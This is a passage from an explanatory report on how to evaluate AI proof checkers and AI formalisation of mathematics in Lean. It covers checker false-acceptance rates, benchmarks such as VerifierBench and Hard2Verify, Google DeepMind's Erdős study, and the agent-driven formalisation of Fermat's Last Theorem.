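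Many researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs the checker accepts and the share of wrong proofs it rejects. A checker that rejects everything scores only 50%. But two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can differ widely in how often the proofs they accept are correct. A checker that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones scores 90%, and so does one that accepts 81% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones. In the 1,000-proof example, 50% of the proofs the first checker accepts would be correct, compared with 90% for the second. Readers therefore need both rates and an estimate of how much of the work is correct to begin with.

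### Judging whole proofs

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a September test in theoretical computer science, passes a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs accept it. One of its authors reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all of them correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with so small a sample, as many as 28% of the accepted proofs could still be wrong. The review also doesn't give a false acceptance rate, because measuring that requires proofs known to be wrong.

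In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) present VerifierBench, a set of 888 AI-written proofs for testing proof checkers. The problems come from university courses, doctoral exams, textbooks and a student contest. The researchers had a smaller model check each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied, so that the set would contain proofs that are hard to judge. Specialists with doctoral-level training then read each proof to the end and separated repairable slips from errors that ruin the argument.

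The table shows five of the eleven systems tested. The last column applies each system's error rates to a set of proofs in which one in ten is correct.

| Model | Score for proving undergraduate problems | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 15% |
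| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 29.4% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 94.0% | 51.0% | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 22% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-highest score for writing undergraduate proofs, but when checking proofs, it accepted a larger share of the wrong ones than any other system did. So an evaluator can't infer how well a model checks proofs from how well it writes them.

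The last column is too pessimistic for most real collections of proofs, which contain many with obvious errors. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra. But some of the correct rejections were partly luck. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but its explanation agreed with the specialists' for only 55.1%. An author who received one of the other rejections might have spent a day repairing a sound step.

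Models looked much better in the Open Proof Corpus. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of the 292 test proofs, almost as often as two judges agreed with each other, and Dekoninck and colleagues concluded that AI models judge proofs at human level. But about 84% of the corpus comes from high-school competitions, and the researchers did not select proofs for being hard to judge. GPT-5's false acceptance rate is also uncertain, because it could have been anywhere from zero, if all its mistakes were correct proofs that it rejected, to about 17%, if all were wrong proofs that it accepted.

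#### Grading one proof and ranking many models

Google DeepMind's *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports two results that seem to conflict. In IMO-GradingBench, a model receives an Olympiad problem and an AI-written solution and must classify the solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the human graders only 54.0% of the time. But when a different automatic grader scored solutions from 14 models, each model's average score correlated strongly with its average from human graders, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones.

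The second grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines, which may have helped. But when Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges the official solutions, no model's accuracy rose by as much as five percentage points, and GPT-5's did not rise at all. Averaging probably explains more of the difference. If a grader gives one proof two marks too many and another two marks too few, both marks are wrong, but the errors cancel out in the average.

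*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) similarly found that automatic scores and blind expert scores were highly consistent on competition proofs. These graders are useful for comparing models, but such results are little help in judging whether any particular proof is correct. DeepMind's researchers recommend using their grader alongside human checks.

### Finding the wrong step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models locate errors. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

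GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 89.7% for judging whole solutions but 70.6% for naming the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.7% and 52.5%. Both models located errors better when asked for a verdict on every step, with the first step marked wrong taken as the answer. This raised GPT-5 to 76.7% and Gemini to 66.1%, so part of a checker's apparent weakness can come from how it is prompted.

The weakest checkers marked almost every step correct. Even a fairly strong one, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a solution in which Gemini proved an equation for a single input and then treated it as true in general. Everything in the step was true for that input, so a checker could find the error only by testing whether the argument covered all the others.

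Small error rates on individual steps can cause large error rates in verdicts on whole proofs. Suppose a checker wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps and rejects any proof containing a step it objects to. It will accept a correct 50-step proof with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *LemmaBench* (2026) found that an AI judge working step by step tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. The paper uses the judge's verdicts as a strict lower bound on how many proofs are correct.

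### Finding errors in papers

A research paper may run to dozens of pages and contain one serious mistake. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected arXiv mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors. Two AI checkers each read the papers eight times, and each still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also raised several complaints per paper that matched no known error. Some of those complaints may have been right, because the authors had corrected only the errors they knew about.

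A system that finds about 60% of the errors would still be useful to an author or a referee. Earlier models did far worse on a similar test that covered other sciences as well as mathematics. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were real errors. The two tests contain different papers, so the difference in scores is only a rough sign of progress.

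False alarms matter less when the person reading them knows the paper well. Before the deadline for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, Google offered authors feedback from Gemini on their drafts. In Google's survey, 97% of respondents found it helpful, but an author may well be satisfied with one valuable correction and five mistaken ones. The survey didn't measure how many errors Gemini missed, which the organisers would need to know before letting it accept or reject papers.

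### Why a second opinion may add little

An obvious remedy for unreliable checks is to run several. Suppose that two checkers each accept 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If a proof passes only when both accept it, 81 correct proofs and nine wrong ones pass from the original 1,000, so 90% of the accepted proofs are correct.

Two runs of the same model are rarely fully independent. Suppose that 70 of the 90 wrong proofs that pass the first run contain a kind of error the model never detects. Those 70 will pass every later run too. Even if the later runs reject the other 20 wrong proofs and none of the correct ones, 70 of the remaining 160 proofs, or 44%, will be wrong.

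*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found this pattern in a small test of 21 proofs. Over three trials, three ordinary AI checkers repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs, including one by Aletheia. The researchers' own checker, which must confirm a suspected flaw before rejecting a proof, caught all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish that its false acceptance rate is low. The paper calls an accepted wrong proof a "false negative", while many others would call it a false positive.

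Repeating a check helps catch errors that a model notices only sometimes. Kong and colleagues trained a checker that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable, because a single reading may miss a well-hidden flaw. Majority votes bring smaller gains. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GPT-5's accuracy in the Open Proof Corpus from 89.3% to 90.8%. Pandit and colleagues found that combining up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, was barely better than using one, but letting the model reason for longer raised its score substantially.

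Checking a proof with a different model from the one that wrote it seems sensible. Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models on their own and each other's proofs, and three were least accurate on their own. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8% of those by each of the others. But models from different developers can share a weakness. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed errors most often in solutions that Gemini had written. A specialist or a proof assistant is less likely than another language model to repeat an AI checker's mistakes.

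### The filters in the Erdős study

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows what an AI checker can do in real research. From 2 to 9 December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's list then marked as open. Aletheia includes its own checker, also a language model. The paper reports how many answers met each successive standard.

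| Standard | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers its checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark clearly right or wrong | 200 |
| Answers that were technically correct | 63 |
| Answers that also addressed the intended question | 13 |
| Answers that were apparently new, at least in part | 4 |

Because of the checker, the team did not have to read answers to 488 problems, and Feng and colleagues say they could not have evaluated them all. Most of the mathematicians were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they first quickly narrowed the 212 answers to 27 promising ones. Specialists then examined those carefully and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a correct result was new.

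The checker had passed all 200 graded answers, but 137 of them, more than two thirds, were fundamentally flawed. The false acceptance rate is harder to calculate because the published figures don't include how many correct answers the checker rejected. If it rejected a wrong answer to every one of the other 488 problems, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. If some of those rejected answers were correct, or Aletheia gave no answer to some problems, there were fewer wrong answers and the rate was higher.

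#### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Fifty answers were technically correct but missed the point of the question, often because Aletheia interpreted it in a way that made it trivial. Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's website, so it sometimes used a different accepted meaning of a technical term. In other cases, someone had copied a problem wrongly or left out a condition. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question, but outside experts then discovered that Erdős himself had misstated it in a 1995 paper.

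A checker that tests only whether the argument follows from the statement would be right to accept all 50, but they are failures for a mathematician who wants the answer to what Erdős was asking. So 31.5% of the graded answers were right by the checker's standard, and 6.5% by the mathematician's.

Specialists did not always agree on whether a proof was correct. For problem 1051, Aletheia justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four mathematicians thought this acceptable, while a fifth considered it too vague and marked the proof incorrect. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a proof from another run.

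#### Old answers to open problems

The longest and hardest part of the study was checking whether the answers were already known and whether they addressed the right question. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team searched the literature and consulted others. *From Solvers to Research* reports five new solutions and eight old ones, the split given in an earlier version of the paper. The survey also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving open problems. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

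Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four new solutions would merit a research paper on its own. They thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems, except possibly problem 1051. The study is still unusually informative about checking because the team published its failures.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people assume that checking work is easier than doing it, and this is true when an answer comes with a quick test. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, a counterexample to a conjecture may take years to find but only an afternoon to check.

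A long prose proof has no such test. The reader has to check every step, including those the author left out, and a language model can make a bad step sound as confident as a good one. Establishing that a proof is new can take even longer, as it did in the Erdős study.

Pandit and colleagues tested the assumption by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers took this as a sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks.

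The comparison is a weak test of checking, because a model can check as well as it solves without catching a single error. Suppose it gets 60% of its steps right and then, as a checker, marks every step correct. It agrees with the human annotators on exactly the 60% that were right. To check better than it solves, it only has to flag more wrong steps than right ones. The experiment therefore shows that the models' checking had some value, but not whether it was good enough to rely on.

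### Evidence for triage and for final acceptance

Tao suggests that journals could triage submissions by automatically flagging those with inadequate verification, missing citations or incoherent writing, much as they already screen for plagiarism. He does not think journals can do without human referees.

The two uses require very different error rates. In the example with 1,000 proofs, a checker with a 10% false acceptance rate accepts 180, including 90 of the 100 correct proofs. This is good triage if a specialist reads all 180. If nobody reads them, half of the accepted proofs will be wrong. To make 99% of the accepted proofs correct, the checker would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.1%.

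Showing that the rate is this low takes a very large test. If a checker accepts none of *n* wrong proofs, its true false acceptance rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. The checker would therefore have to reject every one of around 3,000 wrong proofs. VerifierBench has only 888 proofs, including the correct ones. For triage, 300 wrong proofs would be enough to measure a rate of 10% to within three or four percentage points.

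The evaluator should also have people read a random sample of the rejected work, because a checker that rejects half of the correct proofs can do a lot of damage without anyone noticing. The test proofs should come from the same kind of source as the real ones. A checker that does well on Olympiad solutions may do badly on research papers, and one tested on human errors may miss those that AI systems make.

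A checker with a low error rate on single attempts can still be inadequate if a system may try again after each rejection. Suppose a harness keeps generating proofs of a statement that its model can't prove, and the checker accepts each wrong proof with an independent probability of 10%. The chance that it accepts at least one is 65% after ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88% after 20. One of TCSAlgBench's two measures is vulnerable to this problem because it counts a theorem as proved if the checker accepts a proof from any of several runs. To find out whether a checker is safe to use inside such a harness, an evaluator has to test it on the proofs that the harness finally submits.

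## Testing systems that translate mathematics into machine-checked form

A proof assistant accepts far fewer wrong proofs than a language model that reads prose, but it can check only what is written in its own formal language. Until recently, translating proofs into such a language took so long that few mathematicians tried. In August 2026, a team of AI agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Evaluators of work like this have to check whether Lean accepts the proof, whether the formal statement means what it should, and whether other people can use the code.

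### From prose to a checked proof

A formalisation consists of definitions, a statement and a proof. The definitions come first, because nobody can state a theorem about odd numbers in Lean until "odd" has been defined. Most users take them from Mathlib, the large community library built on Lean. Mathlib defines a whole number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*m* + 1 for some whole number *m*, and as even if *n* = *r* + *r* for some whole number *r*.

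With a proof added, the theorem that the sum of two odd numbers is even looks like this:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨j + k + 1, by rw [hj, hk]; ring⟩
```

The first line is the statement. The second takes a whole number *j* with *m* = 2*j* + 1 and calls that equation `hj`, and the third does the same for *n*, using *k*. The last line gives *j* + *k* + 1 as the number that, added to itself, makes *m* + *n*. `rw` substitutes the two equations and `ring` does the algebra to confirm this.

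Commands such as `rw` and `ring` are tactics, small programs that work out the detailed steps for the user. Because a tactic may contain a mistake, it has to produce a complete proof, and Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step against the rules of logic. *From Solvers to Research* explains that acceptance ultimately depends on the kernel. A language model can therefore write Lean code by guesswork, since bad guesses waste time but a correct kernel rejects them.

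Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat’s Last Theorem* compares explaining a proof to Lean with explaining it to Diophantus, a Greek mathematician who lived about 1,800 years ago and would first need to learn about zero and negative numbers. A Lean library supplies most of this background, but only in areas it already covers. In September 2025, the number theorist Kontorovich (2025) wrote in *The Shape of Math To Come* that he could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them.

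### The limits of the check

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions. Most Lean proofs assume at most three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists the ones a proof uses. The list also shows whether the author has left a gap with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean provisionally accepts in place of a proof.

A user who skips this list can be fooled. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a mismatch in how Lean extracts part of a text string, as the company describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). When asked for one character from a position far beyond the end of a string, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, but the faster compiled version returned the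 whole string. The company used both versions to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The trick used an option called `native_decide`, which tells Lean to trust compiled code as well as the kernel, and its use appeared as a fourth axiom in the list. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Kernels can also have bugs, and Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written kernel makes such an error much less likely to go undetected.

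No kernel can detect that a correct theorem is the wrong theorem. Lean's convention for subtraction shows how easily this happens. The natural numbers have no negatives, so when someone subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, Lean returns 0. In Lean, therefore, 2 − 3 = 0. Now consider the claim that *n* − 1 is less than *n*:

`theorem sub_one_less (n : ℕ) : n - 1 < n`

The statement *n* − 1 < *n* fails when *n* is 0, even though it looks obvious, because subtraction in the natural numbers (ℕ) gives 0 − 1 = 0. Requiring *n* to be positive or using integers (ℤ) instead fixes it.

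A mistake that makes a statement false is fairly easy to discover, because every attempt to prove it fails. A mistake that makes it easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an accountant wants to prove that a company never makes a loss and writes

`theorem no_loss (income costs : ℕ) : 0 ≤ income - costs`

Lean accepts a one-line proof of this for any company, including one with an income of 2 and costs of 3.

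### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the AI company Harmonic. Aristotle produced a Lean proof in about six hours, and Lean checked it in about a minute. The proof was valid, but it answered an easier question than the one specialists considered open.

The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases. Each base *d* is at least 3, and the sum of 1/(*d* − 1) over all the bases is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 = 9 + 7 + 4.

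In the harder version, which Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996, the bases have no common factor and the small powers, including *d*⁰ = 1, are not allowed. In two later papers, Erdős left out the condition on common factors and did not make clear whether 1 was allowed. Aristotle proved the version that allows 1.

That version has a short proof. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and let *x* be the next power on the list. For each base *d*, let *d*^*m* be the smallest power not yet used, so *d*^*m* is at least *x*. The powers of *d* already used add up to

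1 + *d* + … + *d*^(*m*−1) = (*d*^*m* − 1)/(*d* − 1) ≥ (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives a total *S* of at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) sum to at least 1. If the powers used so far can make every number from 0 to *S*, then including *x* also makes every number from *x* to *x* + *S*, with no gap between the two ranges. The list starts with 1, so repeating the argument reaches every whole number.

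Without the 1s, the total for each base falls by one, and the bound on *S* becomes *x* − 1 minus the number of bases. Gaps can then appear, and the argument fails. The condition on common factors also becomes necessary, because if all the bases were even, every sum would be even.

Aristotle did answer a question that Erdős had asked in print, and nobody had noticed how easy the question was. But anyone who read only that a machine had settled an open Erdős problem with a fully verified proof would have overestimated the achievement, and Lean's output gave no indication that the problem was easy.

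### Checking that a statement is faithful

Such cases become more common when people run provers on long lists of statements. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a post on the Xena Project blog, counted about 240 Erdős problems with statements in Lean and 17 with solutions in Lean. Suppose that in a collection of 100 statements, 80 are faithful and very hard, and 20 are unfaithful, including ten with a mistake that makes them easy. If a system proves 10% of the faithful statements and all ten easy ones, it will have 18 verified proofs, and more than half will be of the wrong theorem. That share is well above the collection's 20% error rate because the system is more likely to prove statements that a mistake has made easy.

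It is therefore a poor test of translation to count how many statements compile, or even how many a system can then prove. The most direct test is for a specialist to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. This can take much longer than reading the theorem itself. For example, a formal version of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025, has only one line:

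`theorem wang_zahl_kakeya_dimH (hK : IsKakeya K) : dimH K = 3`

This abridged version states that if *K* is a Kakeya set, its dimension is 3. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. If a mistake in `IsKakeya` meant that no set satisfied it, the theorem would still be true, but proving it would establish nothing about actual Kakeya sets.

An evaluator can test a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it. For example, a definition of evenness should include 4 and exclude 3, and `IsKakeya` should hold for a solid ball of diameter 1 but not for a single point. Two people can also formalise the statement separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This catches slips but not a misunderstanding that both people share.

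Some researchers train models to score how well a formal statement matches its source. *From Solvers to Research* describes one such model, FormalAlign, and warns that its score may reduce the effort of review but does not establish that the two statements mean the same thing. These models have the same weakness as AI checkers of ordinary prose.

Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the incorrect one. He would happily use a system that wrote only ten papers a year with formally verified proofs, but only if he could read formal statements well enough to be sure they meant what he intended.

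### What the benchmarks measure

Most formalisation benchmarks give the system a formal statement and require only a proof. Scoring is easy and strict because Lean checks the proof automatically, but these benchmarks don't test whether the system can translate the question into formal language. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal, but experts had first translated the problems for them.

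By 2025 the best systems could prove nearly every statement in miniF2F, so researchers needed harder ones. In August 2026, Xena's *The Annals Challenge* introduced 50 statements that correspond to theorems the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in the 2020s. A team under Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote the statements and had to add many new definitions to Mathlib to do so. The team asked AI systems to prove the statements and asked people to formally state more of the journal's theorems.

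Lean has a public leaderboard with problems of similar difficulty. On 23 November 2026, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover ranked first with 264 solved, including the Kakeya statement. Some problems also ask for definitions. One requires the solver to define the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object used to study the curve's points, and then prove that it has the properties that characterise it. The required proof prevents a solver from giving an empty definition that makes everything easy to prove.

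The leaderboard ranks systems by the number of problems they solve. It relies on solutions that outside teams submit, so it doesn't give a success rate per attempt or a cost per proof. It also doesn't show how well a system would translate a theorem from a paper on its own.

Lean's check also doesn't measure the quality of the code. A 50-line proof and a 5,000-line proof of the same theorem both pass if they are correct. To test quality, an evaluator can measure length and compilation time, look for duplicated lemmas, and check whether the results are general enough to use elsewhere. For example, the theorem about odd numbers above covers only integers, while Mathlib's version also covers many other number systems, so its users don't need a separate proof for each.

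A stricter test is whether a library's maintainers accept the code. GPT-f, an early language-model prover, passed this test on a small scale. The maintainers of Metamath, another proof system, added 23 of GPT-f's proofs to their main library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

### Gauss on prime numbers and sphere packing

Large projects test abilities that single theorems do not, such as choosing intermediate results and keeping thousands of definitions consistent. These projects used to take people years. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser on average than the way a grocer stacks oranges. Thomas Hales and his colleagues took more than a decade to formalise its proof.

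In January 2024 Tao and Kontorovich set out to formalise the strong prime number theorem in Lean. It says that the number of primes up to *x* differs from the integral of 1/ln *t* between 2 and *x* by at most

*Cx* exp(−*c*√(ln *x*)),

where *C* and *c* are positive constants. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had completed the formalisation in about three weeks, with about 25,000 lines of Lean. Mathematicians had given it a detailed plan in prose and expert guidance along the way.

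In early 2026 Math Inc. used Gauss to formalise the proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, which took about 200,000 lines of code. For the 8-dimensional proof, a human team had already spent nearly two years on a plan and part of the code. Gauss saved a lot of work in both projects, but neither shows what it could have done with only a published paper.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of labour, in which Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human as "project manager".

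### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work. Buzzard began a project in 2024 to formalise a modern version, with public funding of £1 million over five years. As Buzzard explains in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, formalising the whole argument would have meant about 2,000 pages of technical mathematics, while a typical project covered at most a few hundred. He therefore promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew in the 1980s.

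Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of an unreleased Claude model, working in parallel, formalised the theorem's entire proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. The finished proof contains about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group led by Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic. Prove2Me keeps a graph of all the theorems and their dependencies, so an agent can pick an unproved theorem and work on it without knowing the rest of the argument. Because the platform handled part of the project management, the result measures Claude and Prove2Me together.

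#### False statements and circular arguments

The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, and some were false. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. A second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had addressed only in general terms. Nobody could have proved the false lemma in Lean, so the second review prevented wasted work but was not needed to keep the final theorem sound.

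Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved before the work had been fully checked. The platform verifies each theorem separately, assuming the ones it depends on. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both would pass even though neither had a proof. The team therefore planned to recompile everything and confirm that no theorems depended on each other in a circle. The published version uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passed two external checkers. One of them, comparator, confirmed that the final statement matches the version of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib.

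Buzzard also compiled the code and ran comparator on it. In a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the proof checks out. He notes that the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formalisation by other mathematicians covers the odd regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so the two together cover every odd prime exponent.

The statement is unusually easy to check for faithfulness, because it mentions only positive whole numbers, addition and powers. The difficulty is all in the proof. In much of modern mathematics, even the statement of a theorem requires long definitions. One example is automorphic representations, which are central to a large web of conjectures called the Langlands programme. *Accelerating mathematics*, another post from Buzzard's blog, says that writing down their definition in a proof assistant would be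 an extremely long project. A system that formalised a theorem about them could make a mistake in any of the definitions it needs, and few people would be able to find it.

#### Human help and cost

According to Anthropic's timeline, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities, such as by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. But the agents had a published exposition of the proof to follow, Mathlib to build on, and 106 files to adapt from Buzzard's project and the one on regular primes. "Largely autonomous" fairly describes the work done in those 11 days, but not all the work the proof depends on.

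The run used about six billion output tokens, the small units of text that language models write. Anthropic has not published a cost. A commenter on Hacker News estimated about $300,000, or about $10 per theorem, based on a price of $50 per million output tokens for a comparable Claude model. The estimate leaves out the text that the agents read, failed attempts and staff time, but Anthropic presumably pays less than its customers do. The true cost may well have been lower than the budget of Buzzard's project, which promised to cover less of the proof but also to produce other things.

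A smaller experiment is more relevant to people without such a budget. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days. The company chose both examples and reported no failures on other theorems of this size, so the examples do not give a success rate.

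### Code that others can use

Buzzard says the Fermat formalisation "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. He was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was right, and the Lean version follows the early literature. He values it mainly as evidence that AI systems can now formalise thousands of pages of hard mathematics from end to end.

The code is much less convenient to use than Mathlib. It takes nearly 20 times as long to compile, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. Besides the main theorems, it contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas in individual proof files, where other proofs cannot easily use them. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the code is not yet in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib. In June 2026 Tao had described the same problem on a smaller scale when formalising estimates in analytic number theory, where AI produced overlong code and organising it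 became a new burden.

The agents also proved several famous theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. This was sensible given the goal, but a number theorist who needs one of these theorems for another purpose may find that the Lean version doesn't apply. Buzzard told Anthropic that such AI-written code was now robust enough to build on. The proof supports this, because its later theorems rely on thousands of earlier ones, but a project can reuse its own results more easily than outsiders can.

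A library's designers have to settle questions that a single proof can avoid, such as which definition of a curve to use. If one project defines a curve by an equation and another defines it as an abstract geometric object, their theorems cannot be combined until someone proves that the definitions agree. With ten definitions, there could be 45 pairs to compare, but a library that chooses one as its standard only has to compare the other nine with it. The choice matters for years because everything people add later depends on it.

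Tau Ceti is an attempt to hand more of this work to AI. AI systems write the library according to plans that people have audited. They also review contributions, including whether they are coherent, reusable and compatible with Mathlib, using rules that people write and update. Lean Pool is a separate archive that collects independent formalisations. An archive is enough for checking whether a theorem is true, but people need a library to build on that theorem and prove the next one.

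### Has formalisation become routine?

In early 2026, many mathematicians could reasonably have doubted that AI systems could formalise published research. Mayeux (2026), in *Formalizing All Indexed Mathematics as a Benchmark for General Reasoning*, wrote that AI systems got stuck on the first lines of a random published article. He was formalising dilatations of categories, a recent construction that extends the idea of a fraction. He reported that current systems could not do this correctly, so he wrote most of the code himself and guided the systems through the rest. He did not name the systems or say how many attempts he made.

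His paper appeared in June, two months before the Fermat run, and his general claim was soon out of date for the strongest systems. His own case may still be informative, because a new construction may be explained in only one paper that few people have read, while Fermat's Last Theorem has decades of careful exposition behind it. A new construction also requires new definitions, and a system can write a wrong definition that Lean still accepts.

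Buzzard expects that mathematicians will formalise modern research "on the fly". Superinteressante's *Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat* quotes him telling *Nature* that two years earlier this had been fantasy. But he has not declared his own project finished, and still plans to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof, which he doubts Anthropic will do.

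OpenAI's October release casts some doubt on the more optimistic view. Most of its main results had no complete Lean proof, even though OpenAI had one of the strongest models in the world and good reason to show that the results were correct. Some results may have needed definitions that Mathlib lacked, and OpenAI may have preferred to publish early and formalise later.

The evidence supports calling proof translation nearly routine for the best-equipped teams when the theorem is well documented and the library already contains the definitions needed to state it, but it is much weaker for new theories. Kontorovich worried in 2025 that formal libraries would never catch up because mathematics was growing faster than they were. If mathematics grows at rate δ and formal libraries at rate ε, the formalised share is proportional to e^((ε − δ)*t*), which shrinks towards zero when δ is larger than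 ε. Anthropic's agents wrote five times as much Lean in 11 days as Mathlib's contributors had in years, so the speed of writing is no longer the main obstacle. However, publishing those 13 million lines added none of them to Mathlib, and how fast it can absorb such work depends on how quickly people, or reviewers they trust, can choose the definitions and tidy the code.

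## Testing routine calculation

A test of single steps reveals little about routine calculation, because a system that almost never makes a mistake on one line of a mortgage table may still get most long tables wrong.

### How small error rates add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and any mistake spoils the final answer, a system gets an *n*-step calculation right with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets 100 steps right about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90%. For the 300 lines of a twenty-five-year mortgage table, the success rates are 5% and 74%.

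To find how many steps the system can complete at a success rate *s*, set *p*^*n* equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln *p* = ln *s*, and so

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

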